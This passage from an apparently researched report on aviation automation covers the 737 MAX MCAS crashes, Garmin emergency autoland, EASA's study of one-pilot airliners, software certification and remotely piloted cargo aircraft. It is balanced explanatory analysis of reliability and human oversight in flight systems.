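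In *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot*, Richardson, Truong and Choi analysed a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots about their acceptance of the system. Pilots who found it more useful also reported using it more. The survey can't show which came first, since pilots may leave the system on because they find it useful, or come to find it useful after using it for months without trouble.

Pilots may stop trusting the system after an error. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites a pilot who said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Given the lives the system has saved, turning it off over one spoiled attack run would be an overreaction, but it would be reasonable if the system had flown an aircraft into the ground.

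### MCAS: one sensor and repeated activation

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column too easy to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software intended to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s.

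MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again from the new position. The stabiliser had a little under 5 degrees of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit.

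An earlier version of MCAS was much safer because it activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high, and it could move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and roughly quadrupled the movement. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so without the g-force condition a single faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly.

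Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup. It assumed that they would recognise an unwanted activation and begin to correct it within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only 1.1 degrees. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

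Pilots also did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of their manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose training specialists still believed that it activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres.

On 28 October 2018, a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached their destination. Their maintenance report did not mention switching off the trim. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who made weaker corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

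Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to respond by switching off the electric trim. In an internal analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after takeoff and gave a reading of about 75 degrees. The crew switched off the electric trim, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

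The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each high angle of attack, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

When two sensors disagree, MCAS can be turned off without working out which one is wrong, because the 737 MAX can fly safely without it. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 flights. With one sensor, MCAS could activate falsely that often. With two, both would have to fail on the same flight and give similar readings, which would happen less than once in 10 billion flights if the failures were independent. Ice or a repeated maintenance error could affect both sensors, so the real risk would be higher.

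### Emergency autoland: replacing a pilot who has collapsed

Garmin, an American avionics company, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft, where the pilot may be the only person aboard who can fly. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, the system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing. All six people aboard died, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

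A passenger or pilot can start Autoland with a button, or it can start by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, a long period without pilot input, or unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level out. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, says that an automatic start allows two minutes to cancel. An automatic start is therefore step six on the ten-step scale. The pilot can still cancel later with the autopilot disconnect button.

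Autoland first sends a distress call and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists weather, wind, runway length and the presence of a control tower among the factors used to choose an airport. The airport must also have a published satellite-guided approach. Autoland flies that approach, uses a radio altimeter to time the landing, steers along the runway by satellite position and brakes to a stop. On some aircraft it then shuts down the engines.

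Autoland can't detect other aircraft and does not follow TCAS orders, so any aircraft it meets has to do all the avoiding. If another aircraft is blocking the runway, Autoland will land anyway. If it loses the satellite signal, it keeps flying straight until the signal returns.

These limits make sense when the alternative is a crash. Phil Straub, head of Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company designed the system for a "post-catastrophic" event. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than for automatic landing on airliners, which needs duplicate or triplicate equipment. If Autoland crashed once in 1,000 landings, it would reduce the risk of death from near certainty to 0.1% for passengers whose only pilot is unconscious, but it would make landing 100 times more dangerous for a healthy crew whose risk of a fatal crash is one in 100,000.

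### The Colorado landing

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency involved a healthy crew. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The two pilots, flying without passengers, put on their oxygen masks. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that, according to the operator, the emergency descent mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, as designed. The pilots left Autoland on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

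The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had to consider cloud, mountains, ice and an unexplained loss of pressure. They monitored the system and were ready to take over. The company also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems, which meant the crew could not keep some functions and cancel others. One pilot said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Autoland kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" while the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

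The account of what happened in the cockpit comes from the operator. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quoted the FAA as saying it was investigating, while the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria. The Air Current later reported that the pilots had not spoken publicly.

In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's decision. Joe does not count the landing as a save, because the pilots would probably have managed without Autoland. In his experience training pilots for pressure loss, those who take the controls first do better than those who start by pushing buttons. Deanna defends the decision as one of several acceptable choices in a stressful emergency, although she would probably have flown the aircraft herself.

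The crew's decision was reasonable if the operator's account is right. Cancelling Autoland would have given them back the radio and the choice of runway, but they would have had to hand-fly or reprogram the autopilot in icy cloud while wearing oxygen masks. However, their ability to supervise Autoland was limited. The Air Current found that the King Air's flight manual supplement did not mention that Autoland can't abandon a landing, and it was unclear whether any operators had developed formal training. If a vehicle had blocked the runway, the pilots would have had only seconds to find out that they had to intervene.

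One success is almost no evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing the same test. Garmin's flight tests are better evidence that Autoland works, but they can't show how crews will behave around it. Joe Casey estimated that equipped aircraft had flown about 250,000 hours by the end of 2025 without anyone pushing the button in an emergency. As of October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still listed only the Colorado activation.

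### What MCAS lacked

The three systems differ most in what happens when they activate by mistake:

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign | Emergency autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | No time left to avoid the ground | High reading from one sensor | Button, pressure loss or signs that the pilot is unresponsive |
| Protection against a false trigger | Hardware and software checks | None in the software | Time to cancel |
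| Likely result of a false activation | A brief, unwanted climb | Repeated nose-down movement | A diversion and a closed runway |
| What pilots knew | Its purpose and how it recovers | Nothing before the first crash | Its purpose, but few of its limits |
| How pilots could stop it | Override | Switches that also disabled electric trim | One button |

MCAS was the weakest in every row, so the table can't show which fault mattered most, but the accidents give some clues. The Lion Air crew who survived had never heard of MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew died even though Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond. The switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further, but they left it where MCAS had put it and cut off the motor that could have moved it back. Knowing about a system therefore can't make up for a way of stopping it that fails when pilots need it.

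An unreliable sensor matters less if a false activation does little harm. If MCAS had kept its original limit of 0.6 degrees and acted only once, a faulty sensor would have been a nuisance. Boeing instead gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and removed one of the conditions for activating it. Autoland can rely on cruder evidence that a pilot has collapsed, because a mistaken activation usually ends with a safe landing at an airport the pilot didn't choose.

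The pilot's condition also matters. Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot has almost certainly failed to act, and Autoland was designed for a pilot who is unable to fly. MCAS overruled alert pilots who were flying normally, so when its sensor was wrong, it turned a safe flight into an emergency. A system that can overrule a capable pilot in normal flight has to be far more reliable than one that acts only when a crash is otherwise likely.

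The Air Force Research Laboratory moved Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. Air Combat Command has described plans to modify the fighter fleet over five years as engineers combine Auto GCAS with a system that avoids other aircraft. Autoland is spreading too. Ryan (2026) reported in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that American and European regulators had approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO by September 2026. It remains an emergency system, and the King Air's flight manual supplement prohibits using it in normal operations.

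## The European study of airliners with one pilot

Emergency autoland protects small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. In an airliner, a second pilot can take over, and on ordinary flights that pilot also checks the first one's work. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) whether better automation could do part of the second pilot's job. EASA commissioned the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, its German counterpart DLR and several smaller partners to study the question on a budget of €930,000, and published the main results in June 2025.

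The study covered two proposals. In "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on the longest flights so that two can stay at the controls, and eMCO could reduce the number of pilots needed. In "single-pilot operations" (SiPO), only one pilot is aboard. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, a standard called an "equivalent level of safety".

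### How the researchers assessed the risk

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined 25 situations in cruise, from a routine radio call to an engine failure or a hijacking. For each, they compared what two pilots do now with what one pilot could do alone, and looked for ways to make up for any shortfall. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

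This method finds ways safety could get worse, but it doesn't produce an accident rate. Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have new systems to monitor the lone pilot and to brief the pilot who had been asleep, but gave no details. The researchers therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work, which left a large gap in the study.

### Nine crews in an A350

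In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) examined how pilots cope alone when something goes wrong. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until a problem required calling the captain back. The captain was not supposed to act or help with decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess. The captains had not actually slept, but had waited in a briefing room or coffee bar.

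In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal, seemed to recover and then got worse, while bad weather closed Lisbon airport, the obvious place to divert. Most of the pilots flying alone found this manageable, with a median rating of 3 out of 10 for mental demand. In the other scenario, the aircraft lost one hydraulic system over the North Atlantic and then a second. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps, but three rated their mental workload between 8 and 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another alarm.

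In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying began a diversion without waiting for the captain. In four of those eight, the crew later changed the destination. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and discovered the mistake while briefing the captain.

Two pilots together also made questionable choices, so these corrections are weaker evidence for a second pilot than they first appear. One captain, back in the cockpit, missed the same closure notice and first chose Lisbon. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, perhaps deliberately for extra margin. That ruled out every nearby runway, so they chose to fly about an hour further to London with two failed hydraulic systems. The experiment had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout, so it can't show how many poor decisions came from flying alone.

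Captains broke the waiting rule by helping too early in five of the medical runs and six of the hydraulic ones, and several pilots called a fixed wait artificial. On a real flight, a captain who started helping that early might still be half asleep. Pilots also said they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might turn out to be nothing.

### Five crews short of sleep

A second experiment let the resting pilot sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, brought five crews to an A320 simulator at three in the morning, after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, an airport closure ended the single-pilot period after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes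 later.

Crews with a freshly woken pilot pressed the fire button almost as quickly as the others, taking an average of 1.0 minute compared with 0.9 minutes. They took longer to clear the warning completely, but that step was not urgent. However, one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

The captains had more trouble staying alert. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that after a long spell alone, the pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up. The experiment probably exaggerated their fatigue, because it banned coffee and food and started in the middle of the night. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but recruitment was difficult. Only five crews took part, each flying one version,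 so the researchers did not attempt statistical tests.

### What the second pilot provides

A pilot's sudden collapse is rare. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites an American rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. But in the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that a lone pilot is far more likely to become drowsy or confused than to have a heart attack.

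A colleague in the next seat notices such problems fairly well. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could match this. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but they may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light changes. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, as they already may when one pilot naps. But if a problem began at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

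Cross-checking is even harder to replace. Software can compare an altitude setting with a clearance, but judging whether a diversion is wise requires understanding the whole situation. A pilot who checks their own mistaken decision is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused it. This is the most extreme case of the shared errors described in the first section.

After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what had happened and put on a mask in that time. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The lone pilot must stay strapped in because of turbulence, but the planned solo period lasts two and a half hours, and healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours.

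### One pilot for the whole flight

If the only pilot collapses during takeoff or landing, the aircraft has to detect this almost instantly. It then has to abandon or complete the takeoff, choose an airport and land there. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that an airliner certified to fly with one pilot would therefore need to be able to fly with none. The pilot would remain useful for decisions that nobody had foreseen.

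American accident data from the 1980s show the danger of having no backup. Pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died, all of them in aircraft with a single pilot. There were 51 such cases on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The on-demand aircraft had no emergency autoland, which might prevent some of these deaths today.

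A pilot on the ground could act as the second crew member. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would save no labour and make it harder for the two pilots to communicate, so it is more plausible that one ground pilot would supervise several flights and join whichever needs help. Suppose a ground pilot supervises ten flights, each of which needs help 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, two or more flights will need help at once about 0.4% of the time. But storms and airspace closures affect many flights together, so the real figure would be higher.

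A ground pilot shared among ten flights might rescue one whose pilot was incapacitated, but couldn't continuously check the work of all ten pilots, so most of the cross-checking problem would remain. Like drone crews, the ground pilot would also face long periods of boredom followed by sudden pressure.

Remote piloting would need a secure link that still works when the aircraft is damaged, and a ground station that lets someone quickly understand an unfamiliar emergency. The ground pilot could supervise an automatic landing over a satellite link, as Reaper crews do, but could not land the aircraft by hand. The aircraft would also need a stored routine to follow if it lost both its onboard pilot and its link.

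Authority is another difficulty. If a person on the ground can take over from an unconscious pilot, they could use the same connection to overrule a healthy one, and an attacker might too. Someone would have to decide in advance who controls the aircraft when the pilot aboard insists that nothing is wrong.

### What EASA concluded, and who disagrees

EASA concluded that, with the present cockpit design, equivalent safety between one-pilot cruise and two-pilot flight "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found that several significant problems needed solving before airliners could fly with one pilot throughout.

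The researchers identified plausible ways that flying with one pilot could increase accidents, and found no proof that new equipment would prevent them. They did not find that one pilot is unsafe or estimate how many more accidents there would be, if any, and they could not examine the manufacturers' undisclosed systems. EASA was still right to withhold approval, because two-pilot flying has a long safety record and anyone who wants to replace it should have to supply the evidence.

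The researchers consulted pilots' associations, airlines, regulators and manufacturers. According to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, the subject became so sensitive that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website.

Unions oppose both proposals. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls reducing the number of pilots "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two at every stage of flight. The best safety argument for this position is that a second pilot can catch errors and illnesses that no engineer predicted. But a second pilot helps only when awake. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, in which nearly 77% of respondents reported microsleeps in the cockpit during the previous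 four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but the figure suggests that two pilots in a cockpit aren't always both alert.

Manufacturers could use that survey to argue that planned sleep is better than accidental sleep. According to EASA's project leaflet, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, they were confident of meeting the safety objective. Their strongest precedent is that European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies alone. However, the proposed solo period is more than three times as long as the permitted nap, and it would be a normal part of the flight instead of an occasional remedy for fatigue. Letting one pilot sleep also leaves the other alone for longer, and the simulator captains struggled to stay awake when alone.

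The financial case is less clear than either side suggests. Zon and Roelen expected little saving unless regulators also let crews work longer. With longer hours, a flight could depend on the crew taking their rest as planned. A pilot who woke a colleague early might then leave the crew without enough permitted hours to reach the destination, which would give pilots a strong reason not to call for help.

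EASA plans to introduce pilot monitoring and other "smart cockpit" equipment on flights with two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only if the equipment proves valuable. The second pilot can catch the equipment's failures while evidence accumulates. But good results with two pilots won't show how a lone pilot would behave when relying on the same equipment, so simulator tests would still be necessary.

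In September 2026, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed one pilot to fly some Cessna Citation 500-series business jets certified under the rules for large aircraft. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

### One in a billion

Any system that replaces a pilot must also meet the ordinary standard for airliner equipment: each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. This limit doesn't apply to pilots' mistakes, and the overall accident rate of airliners is much higher than the limit.

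Experience alone can't prove that a failure is this rare. If a failure has probability $p$ in each hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is about $e^{-np}$. To rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$e^{-np}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

By the "rule of three", showing with 95% confidence that failures occur no more than once per billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take 750 years to fly that many hours. The Air Force's drones, at about 300,000 hours a year, would take 10,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

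A backup for a collapsed pilot has an easier reliability target because it is rarely needed. At 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million hours, a backup that failed once in 45 cases would keep the combined risk at one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, about 135 realistic tests without a failure would be enough to demonstrate that failure rate. Zon and Roelen give a risk of about one in a million for sudden, complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is also per flight hour, the backup could fail only once in 1,000 cases, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

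The harder requirement is that the backup must not take control from a healthy pilot and crash. It could do that in any hour of any flight, so the full one-in-a-billion limit applies. MCAS failed in this way on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How engineers certify what they can't test

Engineers can combine hardware parts whose failure rates can be measured. If two independent channels each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and confirming the failure rate of one channel takes roughly 96,000 hours of testing. Two copies of the same software don't give this protection, because a mistake in one is also in the other.

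Regulators fill the gap with design assurance: they control how engineers write and check the software. DO-178C, the usual standard, sets the strictest rules for the most critical software. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition in a decision can change its result on its own. Reviewers independent of the programmers check the work.

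Regulators accept this as a substitute for measuring a failure rate because a disciplined process should leave few dangerous mistakes. The substitute works less well when the requirements are wrong, as they were for the Watchkeeper's touchdown logic and for MCAS.

This method is harder to apply to learned systems, because nobody writes down most of what they do. An engineer can specify that a camera system must recognise runways, but can't list every combination of light, rain and paint that makes a runway look like one. The system instead learns from thousands of example images, which produce a set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. Testing every line of code also reveals little, because one image may run nearly the whole program without showing how the system will treat the next image.

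Evidence about learned systems therefore has to come from their training data and test results. Engineers have to define the conditions in which a system may operate, show that the training examples cover them, and test the system on examples it has not seen. They can also add conventional software that rejects dangerous outputs. But good results on a million images don't establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate, especially if the training and test images lack the same rare conditions.

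Roelen and van Droogenbroeck judged in 2025 that automation lacked a trained pilot's critical thinking in emergencies. Machine-learning systems have advanced quickly since, and some could probably now give a lone pilot a useful second opinion on a diversion. Proving that they would do so reliably is now the larger obstacle.

### Where certification of AI stands

EASA divides AI into three levels, according to how much it leaves to the person. The cockpit examples here are illustrative:

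| Level | Role of the AI | Possible use in a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person with information or suggestions | Ranking airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Works with a person, carrying out or sharing tasks | Replanning the route while the pilot handles a fault |
| 3 | Decides and acts, with or without the possibility of override | Landing after the pilot collapses |

A cross-checking assistant could fall into level 1 or 2. A learned system that took over from an unconscious pilot would be level 3. A system that followed written rules instead, as Garmin's Autoland does, would not need certification as AI.

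In its first AI roadmap, in 2020, EASA expected the first approvals of AI assistance for crews in 2025 and autonomous airliners from about 2035. Its guidance of March 2024 covered levels 1 and 2 but left level 3 for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed general technical requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, while companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

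The FAA published its own roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications. A system that no longer changes is easier to certify because engineers have tested the same version that flies. The roadmap is a plan of work and does not set certification requirements.

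In 2022, an EASA representative named 2027 as the earliest date for airliners to fly with one pilot at the controls. EASA no longer gives a date for cruising with one pilot at the controls or for flights with a single pilot throughout. It now makes both depend on evidence from new equipment on two-pilot flights.

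## Remotely piloted cargo aircraft and pilotless air taxis

European regulators want more evidence before they allow airliners to fly with one pilot in the cockpit instead of two. American companies are already testing small cargo aircraft that they want to fly with no pilot aboard, and China has certified a pilotless aircraft for passengers. In every case someone on the ground can still intervene, and on some test flights a pilot in the cockpit can too.

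### What is flying, and who can intervene

In the last week of August 2026, the start-up Elroy Air flew its Chaparral, a cargo drone that takes off vertically, at Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana. It carried medical supplies, spare parts, food and water. *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026) reported that air traffic controllers handled the drone along with the airport's other traffic and that it flew over houses. Elroy calls the flights autonomous, while the FAA (2026) calls the aircraft remotely piloted. Both descriptions can be right, since a computer can fly the aircraft while a person on the ground supervises.

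The flights provide little evidence about longer trips. According to AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026), Elroy Air would not say how many flights there were, how far they went or whether the aircraft left its operators' sight. The company advertises a range of 450 miles, but its first point-to-point delivery, in December 2025, covered 2.6 miles.

Joby Aviation flew much farther in September, with a safety pilot aboard. The company converted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common in small freight, and flew it in stages from California to North Carolina. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the aircraft flew 3,199 miles with no control input from the safety pilot. Staff in California and South Carolina supervised from up to 2,323 miles away.

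That count excludes anything the supervisors did. They could have sent the aircraft around a thunderstorm without the safety pilot touching the controls. The trip was also a short test of reliability. At about 180 miles an hour, it took about 18 flying hours, and by the rule of three, 18 hours without an intervention only rule out a rate higher than about one every six hours.

In October, Reliable Robotics flew its own Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport, New Mexico's largest commercial airport. According to *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA did not say how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard. The flight shows that the automation can work at a busy airport. If no safety pilot was aboard, it also shows that the FAA was willing to rely on the automation and the radio link there. Reliable has flown a Caravan with no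 one aboard before, but in easier conditions. Aviation Week described a flight of about 12 minutes at Hollister, California, in November 2023, with a remote pilot 50 miles away and observers on the ground.

China has gone further with passengers. Its aviation regulator approved the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 rotors, in October 2023 and its mass production in April 2024. In March 2025 the regulator gave operator certificates to an EHang subsidiary and a company in Hefei, allowing them to sell flights, starting with sightseeing in Guangzhou and Hefei. Passengers have no flight controls. The aircraft follows a preset route while staff in a command centre monitor it. Flying a short loop from a prepared site is much easier than carrying people across a city on demand. Chinese approval also does not bind American or European regulators.

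Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is also going straight to pilotless passenger flight. By 2024 it had made more than 1,600 test flights with five generations of aircraft, according to the NBAA, an American business aviation association. Its sixth, a four-seater that Wisk hopes to certify, first flew in December 2025. Wisk plans to have one person on the ground supervise up to three aircraft.

| Aircraft | Who is aboard | Who can intervene | Approval |
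|---|---|---|---|
| Elroy Chaparral | Nobody | Remote pilot | Demonstration flights |
| Joby's Caravan | Safety pilot | Safety pilot and remote supervisors | Test flights |
| Reliable's Caravan at Albuquerque | Undisclosed | Remote pilot, and any safety pilot | Demonstration flights |
| EHang EH216-S | Up to two passengers | Command centre staff | Chinese design, production and operator certificates |
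| Wisk's sixth generation | Nobody in tests, later up to four passengers | Ground supervisor | Test flights |

### How the Caravan flies from taxi to landing

The autopilot on Reliable's Caravan stays on for the whole flight. It taxis out, takes off, follows the route, lands and taxis in. FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight* says duplicate hardware and software operate the control surfaces and engine.

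The remote pilot sits at a screen with three panels, one for the aircraft's condition, one for a map of nearby traffic and one for commands. Reliable Robotics (2026) says that the pilot will be responsible for the aircraft's safety and will act on instructions from air traffic control. If a controller tells the Caravan to descend, for example, the pilot commands a lower altitude and the autopilot flies the descent. This is supervisory control, as on a Reaper, but it also covers taxiing. Most commands go through two satellite networks, and a ground radio provides a faster connection near airports.

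An always-on autopilot should reduce loss of control and collisions with terrain, two of the most common causes of fatal accidents, according to Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026). This is plausible, since a Reaper stalled over Nevada in 2016 after its pilot switched the autopilot off. But an always-on autopilot would not prevent software errors like those that caused two Watchkeepers to crash while landing.

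### How it detects other aircraft

The Caravan has no pilot on board to look out of the window for traffic, so it has to use sensors. An onboard receiver picks up the satellite positions that many aircraft broadcast. The Caravan also queries other aircraft's transponders, as TCAS does. Only its radar can detect an aircraft that transmits nothing. A processor combines the results and runs a version of ACAS X, which shows warnings and suggested manoeuvres on the remote pilot's map.

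The system's job is to keep the Caravan "well clear" of other aircraft and, if that fails, to avoid a collision. Away from airports, "well clear" means 4,000 feet horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with an allowance of 35 seconds for closing speed. Near an airport, the horizontal distance shrinks to 1,500 feet and there is no time allowance, because aircraft in the landing pattern normally fly close together.

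In August 2025 Reliable Robotics tested a prototype around Hollister under an FAA contract. A Cessna 182 flew planned conflicts with a Cessna Caravan, and a safety pilot aboard the Caravan flew the avoidance maneuvers. The prototype was not connected to the flight controls. After each encounter the remote pilot recorded whether the prototype's guidance had been good and what they would have done.

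The remote pilot judged that 31 encounters needed a warning or guidance. The system gave neither in four of them and unsuitable guidance in six, so it was right in 21 (68%). It was too late in eight of the 31, and once its guidance would have taken the Caravan towards terrain.

Bad sensor data probably caused much of this. The prototype's transponder receiver was often wrong by thousands of feet in distance and hundreds in altitude, and it couldn't tell which direction a reply came from. The pilot's map had no symbol for an aircraft whose direction was unknown, so the intruder was often missing from it. The ground radar sometimes lost aircraft for no clear reason. It also never detected a small drone, even one with a reflector that should have made it as visible as a light aeroplane. In earlier laboratory tests with simulated traffic, the same system gave timely and appropriate guidance.

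The tests are therefore stronger evidence about the sensors than about ACAS X's calculations. The 68% is also not quite an accuracy rate, because it counts every disagreement with the remote pilot as an error. That pilot was directing the test, so probably knew where the intruder would come from. On an ordinary flight, a remote pilot would see only the faulty map and would have trouble recognising bad guidance.

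Signal delay was a smaller problem. Messages took an average of 414 milliseconds to reach the aircraft. If the return journey takes as long, the round trip uses less than a second of a 35-second warning, far less than the five seconds a pilot takes to react.

The question of who has final authority is less settled than the equipment. Reliable's test report gives ultimate authority to the remote pilot, and Urban Air Mobility News' *Reliable Robotics completes detect-and-avoid test programme with FAA* describes the system as support for a pilot who remains responsible for avoiding traffic. According to the airport's announcement, however, the system resolves traffic conflicts autonomously. Hobbs expects remotely piloted aircraft to make last-moment escape manoeuvres by themselves, but the Caravan should not have that authority while its guidance can direct it towards a hillside.

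### What happens when the link fails

The Caravan can already land and taxi without a person, so it should be able to finish a flight after losing its link. Reliable Robotics' *The Autonomous Aviation Solution for the Indo-Pacific Contested Logistics Challenge* promises "fully automated contingency management". In practice the aircraft would have to fly a stored routine like the ones military drones use.

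Avoiding traffic along the way is harder. In the Hollister tests, the ground radio carried the ground radar's reports up to the aircraft and the traffic picture down to the pilot. The radio delivered 91.6% of its data packets on average, below the 98.2% that Reliable had calculated was necessary. On one approach it dropped out for up to a few seconds, in the same places each time. During a dropout, the aircraft lost the radar reports and traffic disappeared from the remote pilot's map. One failure could therefore hide an aircraft without a transponder from both the computer and the pilot.

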